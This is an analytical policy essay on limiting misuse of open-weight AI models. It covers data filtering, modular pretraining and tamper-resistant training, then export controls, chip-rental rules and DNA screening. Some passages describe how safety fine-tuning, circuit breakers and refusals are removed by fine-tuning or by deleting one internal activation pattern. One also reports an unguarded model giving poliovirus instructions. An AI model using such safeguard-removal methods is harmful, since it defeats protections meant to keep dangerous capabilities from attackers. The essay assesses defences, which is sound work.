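Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. Safety fine-tuning seems to add a thin layer of behaviour over the model's existing abilities, and a little more fine-tuning can expose them again. Researchers have responded with tamper-resistant training, which aims to help a model resist later attempts to change it. One approach simulates an attacker's interference during training and adjusts the weights until the model withstands it. Another, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing when it deals with a harmful subject.

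*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers could consistently undo these methods with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. Each step adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. In the paper's own experiments, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that adapts such a model to its own documents could therefore undo the protection without meaning to.

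O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by removing biology that could be relevant to weapons from the text before training. They trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. A program searched each document for terms from a list, and the strictest version of the filter dropped every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the main collection. A milder version, for the last stage of training, used a small language model to review the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. This review took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

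The team tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. It first had to fix the test, because a model could have scored 46% by always choosing the longest answer. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the other protections.

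That is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps took the researchers only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. They accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra cost. They think finding good training material may be harder for an attacker, and point out that the harmless dataset and test they used had cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody knows how much this difficulty would slow a group with expert help, or anyone working on a subject with a large public literature.

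Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using documents that a user supplies later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence the team tried withstood an attack that combined supplied documents with fine-tuning. The researchers argue that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model might add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model could combine dozens of papers and correct the user's mistakes.

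Filtering training data is probably better at removing facts than attitudes. Two other teams filtered out toxic and other harmful text and found that some of the resulting models were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a general tendency to be harmful from many sources, while precise scientific knowledge comes from relatively few documents. Kawin Ethayarajh, a researcher at the University of Chicago, also worried in the Irish Times article that a model which has never seen dangerous material might fail to recognise malicious use. OpenAI nevertheless used filtering for its gpt-oss models. Cyber skills may be especially hard to filter out, because an attacker looking for a software flaw needs much of the same knowledge as a programmer fixing it.

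### Knowledge that a developer can cut out

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of gaps. A developer that wanted to offer vetted laboratories a model with virology knowledge and publish another without it would have to train both, which would be extremely expensive at the largest sizes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM for getting both from one training run. The work is mainly by the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic.

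GRAM gives each sensitive subject its own small group of additional weights, called a module, in every layer of the model. In the main experiment, training on virology text always changed the virology module but changed the general weights only half the time. Most of what the model learned about virology therefore ended up in the module. A developer could delete the dangerous modules before releasing the weights openly, so that users never received them.

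The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a subject's module worked about as well as never having trained on that subject, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. The four modules can be on or off in any combination, so one training run gives sixteen versions, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

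GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, which matters because nobody has reliably labelled the enormous collections of text that developers use. Roland and colleagues scored each model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted the same text equally well, so a score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model. When half the text had no label, filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, and GRAM scored 0.60.

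A score of 0.60 is hard to interpret. Much of predicting a scientific paper is predicting ordinary English, which the model learns from general text, so the score does not mean that the model has kept 60% of its virology. It also does not show that the model is useless to someone planning an attack, and the researchers did not test the models on practical tasks. The blog post by Roland and colleagues adds that larger models fall further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, but are still better at those subjects than smaller models. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many.

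The test of whether an attacker could restore the knowledge was also fairly mild. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, roughly 1/600 of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, mostly failed. An earlier method related to GRAM, from a team that Anthropic (2025) supported, took seven times as much retraining to undo as traditional unlearning. But Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

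In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out the missing knowledge themselves or learn it from documents. The reply was that the developer of a closed model could monitor what users gave it, and that working from documents would at least take more computing power. Only the second point applies to open weights.

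In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentions modular training as a possibly promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied this method, GRAM, to any production model and is not sure it ever will. The company also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant.

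### How abilities grow after release

A published weights file stays the same, but people learn to do more with the model. They can fine-tune it on new material, connect it to a search engine, or write software that lets it use other programs and check its own work. Sometimes they only need a better prompt. Users found, for example, that language models solve more arithmetic problems when told to write out their reasoning first.

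In the GRAM experiments, a finished model gained a new ability. For comparison with their own method, Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone and then froze its weights. They attached small sets of extra weights, called adapters, each trained on one of the four subjects. The virology adapter learned from about 40 million tokens of papers, a quarter of 1% of the amount of general text. With it attached, the model predicted virology text about as well as a model trained on those papers from the start. The technique, called LoRA, dates from 2021, and users could apply it to weights that developers had published years earlier.

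This result makes the attack tests on GRAM look less reassuring. The adapter learned from roughly 80 times as much text as the simulated attacker had, and the virology papers came from Europe PMC, a public repository. The result also seems to conflict somewhat with the finding that filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. The most likely explanation is that the teams measured different things. Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicted the words of scientific papers, while O'Brien and colleagues asked it factual questions, and a model can probably learn to imitate a field's language well before it masters the facts. Neither team used a model strong enough to show whether such training could make a real attack easier.

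A safety test on the day of release therefore gives only a minimum for what people will eventually do with the weights, unless the testers also try the changes that users are likely to make. Even then, they cannot test methods that have not been invented yet.

This later growth matters less while developers keep publishing better models, because an attacker in 2028 would probably choose a new one over an improved version of Kimi K3. But if governments stopped the publication of stronger models, people could still find ways to get more out of the weights already in circulation.

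## What a government can still police after release

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

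The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allows almost any use. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe this as a response to the American order. Z.ai did advertise that customers in any country could run the model on their own hardware. But it must have trained GLM-5.2 well before 12 June, so the order can explain at most the timing and marketing of the release.

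The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models with a single letter to the company. This kind of letter, called an "is-informed" letter, imposes a licence requirement on its recipient instead of on a whole industry. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic complied, although lawyers dispute whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

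The Commerce Department could also ease its restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. By the end of the month, Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to Fortune (2026).

This control was powerful but imprecise. American customers lost access to the models along with foreign ones, and Axios notes that the loss weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that such an order locks most of a laboratory's engineers out of its own models. That probably overstates the effect, because many of those engineers are now citizens or permanent residents.

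Commerce had no similar way to stop GLM-5.2. Even if Z.ai had agreed to withdraw it, people who had already downloaded the weights could have kept using them. The difference between the two cases reflects both GLM-5.2's foreign developer and its published weights. Commerce would also struggle to switch off a model that a Chinese company hosts in China, and it could write to an American open-weight developer if it did so before the weights were published.

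### Whom each tool reaches

A government that cannot recall a file can still act on the places where people get it and the machines that run it, pursue the people who misuse it, and protect their likely victims. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication if a government applies them at the right chokepoints, places that few actors can avoid. A chokepoint for a large company may not stop someone with a single copy, so the table separates the groups a government might want to reach.

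| Tool | Lawful firms | Casual offenders | Organised criminals | States | Main cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites and clouds | Nearly all | Many | Few, except those who need to rent chips | No | They lose the model too |
| Ban on use | Nearly all | Some | Hardly any | No | They must replace the model |
| Ban on government purchase | Government suppliers | No | No | No | Small |
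| Sanctions and the Entity List | The developer and its trading partners | No | No | Only through their companies | Lost trade |
| Limits on compute | Companies that need many chips | No | Hardly any | Partly | Licences, checks and delays |
| Prosecution | Those that break the law | Some | Some, often years later | Rarely | Very small |
| Checks on DNA orders | Customers of suppliers that check | Many | Some | Hardly | Paperwork and some delay |
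| Protection of likely targets | Does not restrict them | Most | Many | Some | Targets or taxpayers pay |

The entries are rough judgements. Nobody seems to have measured how much misuse of open models any of these tools prevents.

### Hosting sites, clouds and bans on use

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that governments can enforce a ban on a published model. He calls a ban on all open models a terrible idea, but he wants the government to test both open and closed models and outlaw those that fail. He argues that attackers would have to get an outlawed model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. In his view, the model would then be available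 only underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid it.

He is answering a common objection, quoted from the AI reporter Tony Peng: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." Peng concludes that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights.

Meta's takedown requests for Llama did not affect the BitTorrent copies, so MacCarthy is wrong that attackers would have to use a large hosting site. Attackers who are content with a small model would not need a cloud company either.

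His argument is stronger for a model as large as Kimi K3. Few criminals own the 18 or more data-centre chips that one copy needs, so many would have to rent them. A cloud company that sells ready-made access to K3 could stop offering it. A company that rents out bare machines is harder to police, because it would have to find out what its customers run on them. It could search for exact copies of the banned files, but fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its files, and customers can encrypt them.

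Renters could also go to clouds outside American control. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that within a day of the release of K3's weights, Alibaba's cloud unit said its system of in-house chips could run the model. Engineers had also adapted it to a computing platform that uses Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies are the real gap in his plan and proposes closing it by cooperating with China, where the two governments have a clear common interest. China would have to restrict some of its most successful technology companies, which seems a lot to ask unless its government comes to fear the same models.

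MacCarthy also points out that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images even though some people break those laws. Guns are a poor comparison, because police can take a gun away from its owner. Copyright is a closer comparison. Enforcement has pushed much piracy off ordinary websites without ending it, and a ban on weights would probably work similarly. Abuse images are also files, and hosting companies match uploads against lists of known images, but nearly every country treats possessing them as a serious crime, and there is no such agreement about model weights.

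How much a ban reduces harm depends on who causes the harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that people would attempt 1,000 attacks a year with a published model, and that a ban discourages 400 of them, all by casual offenders. If those 400 would have caused 40% of the harm, the ban is a success. If they would have caused only 5%, because skilled groups do most of the damage, the ban prevents very little harm despite stopping 40% of the attempts. Peng's objection is strongest for the rare attack by a capable group, which is also the kind that worries governments most.

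A ban causes more disruption when more people use the model lawfully. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61% of usage among the top models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. OpenRouter is only one platform, but the figure suggests that banning all Chinese models would force many firms to rebuild products. Banning one model that had failed a test would disrupt far less, since most firms could move to another.

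Bans on government use have a narrower purpose. In 2025, several American states barred the Chinese company DeepSeek's app from government devices, mainly because they worried about where the data went. Such a rule can protect an agency's own information and has little effect on other users, but it doesn't stop someone from attacking the agency with a downloaded model.

### What Washington did about Kimi K3

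The American government had an unusually clear opportunity to use these tools with Kimi K3. Moonshot announced the model in mid-July 2026, and American technology shares fell. The White House made its accusations after the announcement but before Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. He wrote that Moonshot had also used more of these chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports these claims and adds that neither Nvidia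 nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House.

These remain allegations. Feng notes that Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it trained K3 on. The company told a Chinese newspaper in July that the model's performance came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. But a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company had found it increasingly hard to obtain data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and had started distilling from Google's and Meta's, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That supports part of the White House's account, but it comes from an anonymous source and does not show how much distillation contributed to K3.

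A technical analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, also found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Chinese companies could get these chips only by smuggling or renting them. Smuggling was illegal, but the law on renting was much less clear in July. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies appeared able to rent time on chips in other countries, although the Commerce Department now says its rules had forbidden this since 2023. Even if Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand, that alone would not show that it broke a rule it could have understood at the time.

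Semafor reported that Washington had threatened sanctions. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning specific models to banning all Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. However, OpenAI signed an open letter against regulating open models, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has publicly denied wanting a ban.

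None of this stopped the release. Kratsios made his accusations five days before Moonshot published the weights, and once they were published, punishing Moonshot could not take K3 away from anyone who had it. MacCarthy credits a campaign led by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, with persuading the administration to drop the idea of restricting open models. He believes the campaign also kept open models out of the government's voluntary safety reviews.

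By December, the administration had acted mainly against the supply of chips. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a cloud company with close ties to Nvidia, to the Entity List, which names firms that need a licence to receive American exports. It also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, and five companies related to Megaspeed. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that the department is likely to refuse such licences. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing. CNA does not mention Moonshot among the listed companies, and by December there was no public sign that the government had listed it or banned K3.

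Entity listings can seriously damage a company. Apex had paid Megaspeed and other firms about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to a person who spoke to CNA, and deals that large become much harder when a supplier cannot get American chips. A listing might also make a developer more careful about how it trains its next model. But the penalty on Megaspeed came about two years after US authorities began investigating it in 2024. If the government had listed Moonshot instead, K3's users could have kept using the model, and the threat of a listing would matter only to companies that still needed something from the United States.

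### The November rule on rented chips

The administration's broadest response was a rule on renting chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on American technology. It also covers who uses a chip's computing power remotely, whereas earlier rules mainly covered the physical chip.

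Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside China now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, 2026). The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, and foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in any of these places. If a data centre starts renting to such a company after the chips arrive, it needs permission for the change. Data centres that already had these customers must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect, so some existing rentals could continue without one until February 2027.

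The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is roughly 15,800. ChinaTalk calculates that the limit equals about 760 H100s, while Reuters puts it at 750. A company cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work across connected data centres, because the rule adds linked sites together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

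One copy of K3 needs 18 to 20 H100s, so a Chinese company could rent enough chips for roughly 40 copies without reaching the limit. A criminal who wants one copy would be far below it. This part of the rule does not apply to anyone who already owns the chips or who belongs to no company in the countries concerned. ChinaTalk adds that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States.

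The limit does affect some uses of finished models. ChinaTalk points out that it is low enough to cover large inference deployments, which run a model for many users at once. It might therefore restrict a Chinese company that wanted to serve K3 from Malaysia to millions of customers, and perhaps a very large automated operation by a company working for a state, but it hardly restricts ordinary misuse.

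The rule could make a larger difference to training. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their computing power abroad, but about a third of the power in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. In its model, every ten percentage points of this rented capacity that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's supply by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half of it would cause a delay of somewhat more than five months. ChinaTalk warns that a delay in computing power may not delay model capabilities by the same amount, since companies can distil rivals' models and learn from what others have already tried.

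The people who spoke to Reuters expected the effect to be larger for Moonshot, which rents its training chips and prefers foreign providers. One said the company believed that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas capacity, and that its next flagship might not appear until about mid-2027. Z.ai had also fallen behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Anonymous sources made these forecasts within days of the rule taking effect, so the forecasts show only what the companies feared.

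Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing before the rule, are sceptical of chip controls. They observe that three years of tighter limits did not keep China behind, and argue that the limits pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. The narrowing gap is a reason for caution, but it does not show how quickly China would have advanced with unlimited chips. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad during those years, so the record is not a good test of a rule against renting. Z.ai has already begun to adapt. In November it released a model with 750 billion weights, and it claims that a new design lets the model perform as well as models about three or four times as large.

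Enforcement may matter more than the rule's wording. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see, but a data centre may find it hard to verify what a customer's chips are doing. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will apply the new rule firmly, and reports that Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation, bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power was not subject to its rules. The government document containing the new rule also formally withdrew an older control on exporting some model weights, which the government had already stopped enforcing.

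The rule also burdens lawful users. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries. A Malaysian hospital or university accused of no wrongdoing might have to wait for such a server.

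If the rule works, stronger open models will arrive later, and defenders will have more time to prepare. The weights of K3 and GLM-5.2 are already public, so governments can only act against people who misuse those models and protect the targets of that misuse.

### Catching offenders and protecting targets

Prosecution burdens law-abiding users very little, because a government can punish a break-in or a fraud under existing law without deciding whether the model should have been public. But open weights can make the crime harder to investigate. Police can ask the host of a closed model for account details and past conversations, while an attacker who uses downloaded weights may leave such records only on a private computer. Police then have to identify the suspect by other means, such as ransom payments or traces in the victim's network.

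Governments sometimes catch hackers, as they did the two from Scattered Spider who broke into Transport for London's network. Hackers who work for a foreign government are much harder to punish, because their own state will not hand them over. Private gangs in an uncooperative country may be protected in the same way. MacCarthy notes that the United States and China already cooperate against online scam centres and child abuse networks, which suggests that even rivals can sometimes agree to pursue criminals whom neither wants to protect.

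With biological weapons, a government would much rather stop an attempt before anyone succeeds. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, told a Chinese open model without guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic, asked how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was correct, and someone with correct instructions would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

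One of those materials is DNA, which laboratories commonly order from specialist companies. Many suppliers compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks can catch a would-be attacker whether they learned the method from an open model, a hosted model or a textbook. They also cause some paperwork and an occasional delay for honest researchers.

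But the checks are far from reliable. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A government could improve the checks by requiring good screening and testing suppliers regularly. This would not stop a state that can make its own DNA, and buyers could look for suppliers in countries without the rule. Benchtop machines that make DNA could also let some users avoid suppliers, unless the manufacturers build in similar checks.

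Computer attacks have no equivalent physical step, so much depends on how well the targets are protected. Semafor's technology editor argued during the K3 dispute that a country cannot stop software at its border and should strengthen its own defences instead. A hospital is safer from all attackers, whether or not they use AI, if it repairs its software, limits what each account can do and keeps backups out of an intruder's reach. The government can require such precautions from essential services, pay for them where budgets are small, and warn organisations about flaws found with the best hosted models. None of this requires it to find the attackers or know which model they have.

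These defences take time to build. The Decoder noted that K3 was still well behind the leading Western models on tests of cyber skills, which gives defenders some time before open models catch up. Defenders lost a little of that time when the June order took Mythos 5 away from friendly organisations that were using it for defence. Commerce approved some of them two weeks later. A large bank might be able to find and repair its worst weaknesses with a lead of a few months, but a small hospital with old equipment and no security team probably could not, even with free access to the best model.

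## Publishing methods and findings instead of weights

A government that wanted to stop people from sharing Kimi K3 could at least look for a particular 1.56-terabyte file. If Moonshot had published only its technical report, the government would have no such target, because readers could explain the methods in their own words, write new code that uses them, or remember them in their next job.

### How an idea differs from a file

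A method short enough to describe on one page can change what people can do with weights that are already public. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that whether a model refused a request depended largely on one pattern in the numbers that pass between its layers. They found this in 13 open chat models, and removing the pattern stopped most refusals. Hobbyists soon automated the procedure.

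Independent rediscovery also limits how long a secret is worth keeping. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way to send secret messages without first sharing a key, and GCHQ kept it secret. Four years later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who knew nothing of his work, found essentially the same method. The method, known as RSA, came to protect much of the internet. GCHQ did not acknowledge Cocks's work until 1997, 20 years after the MIT researchers had rediscovered it.

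In other ways, a published method is less useful than published weights. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone, and all the successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built the laser. His study is a standard illustration of tacit skill, which is know-how that people have not written down and perhaps could not. Training a large model probably takes a lot of tacit skill, such as the ability to notice early that a run across thousands of chips is going wrong.

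A training method is also of little use without the chips for a training run, but some technical details need far less hardware. For example, a mathematical shortcut for breaking a code might need only a laptop.

Technical details can also spread without publication. Engineers talk at conferences and change employers, and even if a contract forbids them to take documents, they still remember what they worked on. Products also show competitors what is possible and therefore worth trying.

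### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

A paper gives the same knowledge to people who want to misuse it and to people who want to prevent misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for judging which group gains more. The answer differs between fields because it depends on what each group can do with the knowledge. Attackers gain little if they would have found the result anyway, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. Defenders gain a lot only if a remedy exists and they can get it to the people who need it.

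Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers had borrowed their conclusions from computer security, where people have long argued over whether to publish software flaws. Publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the software's maker can write one repair and send it to every user, publication puts pressure on slow makers, and criminals may already know about the flaw. AI research may lack these advantages. If a paper shows how to generate convincing fake messages, no company can send out an update that makes people better at spotting them.

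To illustrate the framework with invented numbers, suppose a researcher finds a new kind of attack. If she publishes it immediately, attackers can use it after one month, and defenders need 18 months to protect everyone. If she tells only a few defenders, protecting everyone takes 30 months, because fewer people can help and managers are reluctant to pay for protection against something nobody will describe.

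| Invented case | Attackers can use it from | Defence complete | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Month 1 | Month 18 | 17 |
| Private warning, slow rediscovery | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 |
| Private warning, fast rediscovery | Month 6 | Month 30 | 24 |

The second and third rows differ only in the speed of rediscovery, but secrecy helps in the second and does harm in the third. An ordinary software flaw may take a few weeks to fix, so security researchers usually warn the maker privately and publish once the fix is out. This practice works less well when the defence takes years.

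### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose largest version had 1.5 billion weights. It warned that people might use such models to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse. It published a paper on the model's design and results but released the weights of only the smallest of four versions, and withheld the training data and training code.

The paper was enough for others to start copying the model. GPT-2 had a familiar design and was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so outsiders could collect similar pages. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had reproduced the largest version and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, and his copy proved weaker than the original. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a model of the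 same size that came close to OpenAI's results. They had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI said that month that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

OpenAI released the larger versions one at a time and published the last on 5 November. In the meantime, outside researchers tested how credible the model's text seemed to people and whether extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

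This does not show that the delay prevented misuse, because the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or people may have misused it unnoticed. The delay produced useful research, but the resulting defence did not last. OpenAI offered a detector for newer models in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later because it was not accurate enough.

GPT-2 is a poor guide to how quickly outsiders could copy a leading model today. Two graduates copied it with borrowed computing power, but they could not borrow enough to copy a leading model now. Fewer people can now use a published method directly, though those few may then publish the weights for everyone else.

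### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to censor a method after the work was done comes from virology. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011, teams under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

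That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this recommendation. The journals were willing to consider withholding the details if the government found a way to give the full text to scientists who needed it, but no workable system appeared. The recommendation also came late, since Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta in September.

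Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. On 30 March the board considered revised papers and reversed its advice, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised text made it clearer that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died from it. Supporters of publication also argued that health officials could look for the same mutations in wild and farmed birds.

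The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper abroad, although export laws often exempt published or basic research. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

The case is mixed on Shevlane and Dafoe's questions. Few people had the laboratory and training to use the papers, which favoured publication. But vaccines take a long time to produce, and it was unclear how much the list of mutations would improve monitoring. Two teams had reached similar results at about the same time, so a third could probably have done so without the papers. Nobody is known to have used the papers for an attack, but such an attack would be rare, so its absence so far is weak evidence either way.

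By the time the board had to decide, the experiments were finished and colleagues already knew about them. The US government had funded both teams and could have raised its concerns before the experiments began. On 29 March 2012, the day before the board reversed its position, the government announced a policy of reviewing such research earlier.

### The encryption warnings of late 2026

In late 2026, AI companies had findings that might be too dangerous to publish. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The RSA encryption method relies on a mathematical problem that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, but a large quantum computer could. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that should resist both kinds of computer. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which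 are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

Two separate discoveries became public within three days, and people easily confused them.

| | Anthropic's lattice papers | The undisclosed discovery |
|---|---|---|
| What became public | Four papers, on 30 November | Only that it exists, on 2 December |
| What it affects | New standards based on structured lattices | Some unnamed algorithms now in use |
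| Who has assessed it | Independent cryptographers and NIST | American and British security agencies |
| Official view of the danger | No practical threat today | No "immediate and widespread threat" |

Anthropic obtained its results with unreleased Claude models, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). It sent the results to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and also gave drafts to the US government. Some of the cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The most important result is a quantum method for attacking certain lattice problems, including the kind behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks at the key sizes people use, but the amount it needs grows much more slowly as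 keys get larger.

A new method can be slower than an old one for small keys but faster for large ones, as two invented formulas show. Suppose the old method takes 2^n steps for a key of size n, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 256, the old method takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^512, which is far slower. At n = 4,096, the old method takes 2^4096 steps and the new one only 2^1728. Anthropic's method overtakes the older ones only at sizes far beyond those in use. Researchers who reviewed it estimated that the necessary quantum computer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

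Anthropic could publish the attack at little risk because nobody can use it, and cryptographers can learn from it. CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. NIST (2026) also remains confident in its standards.

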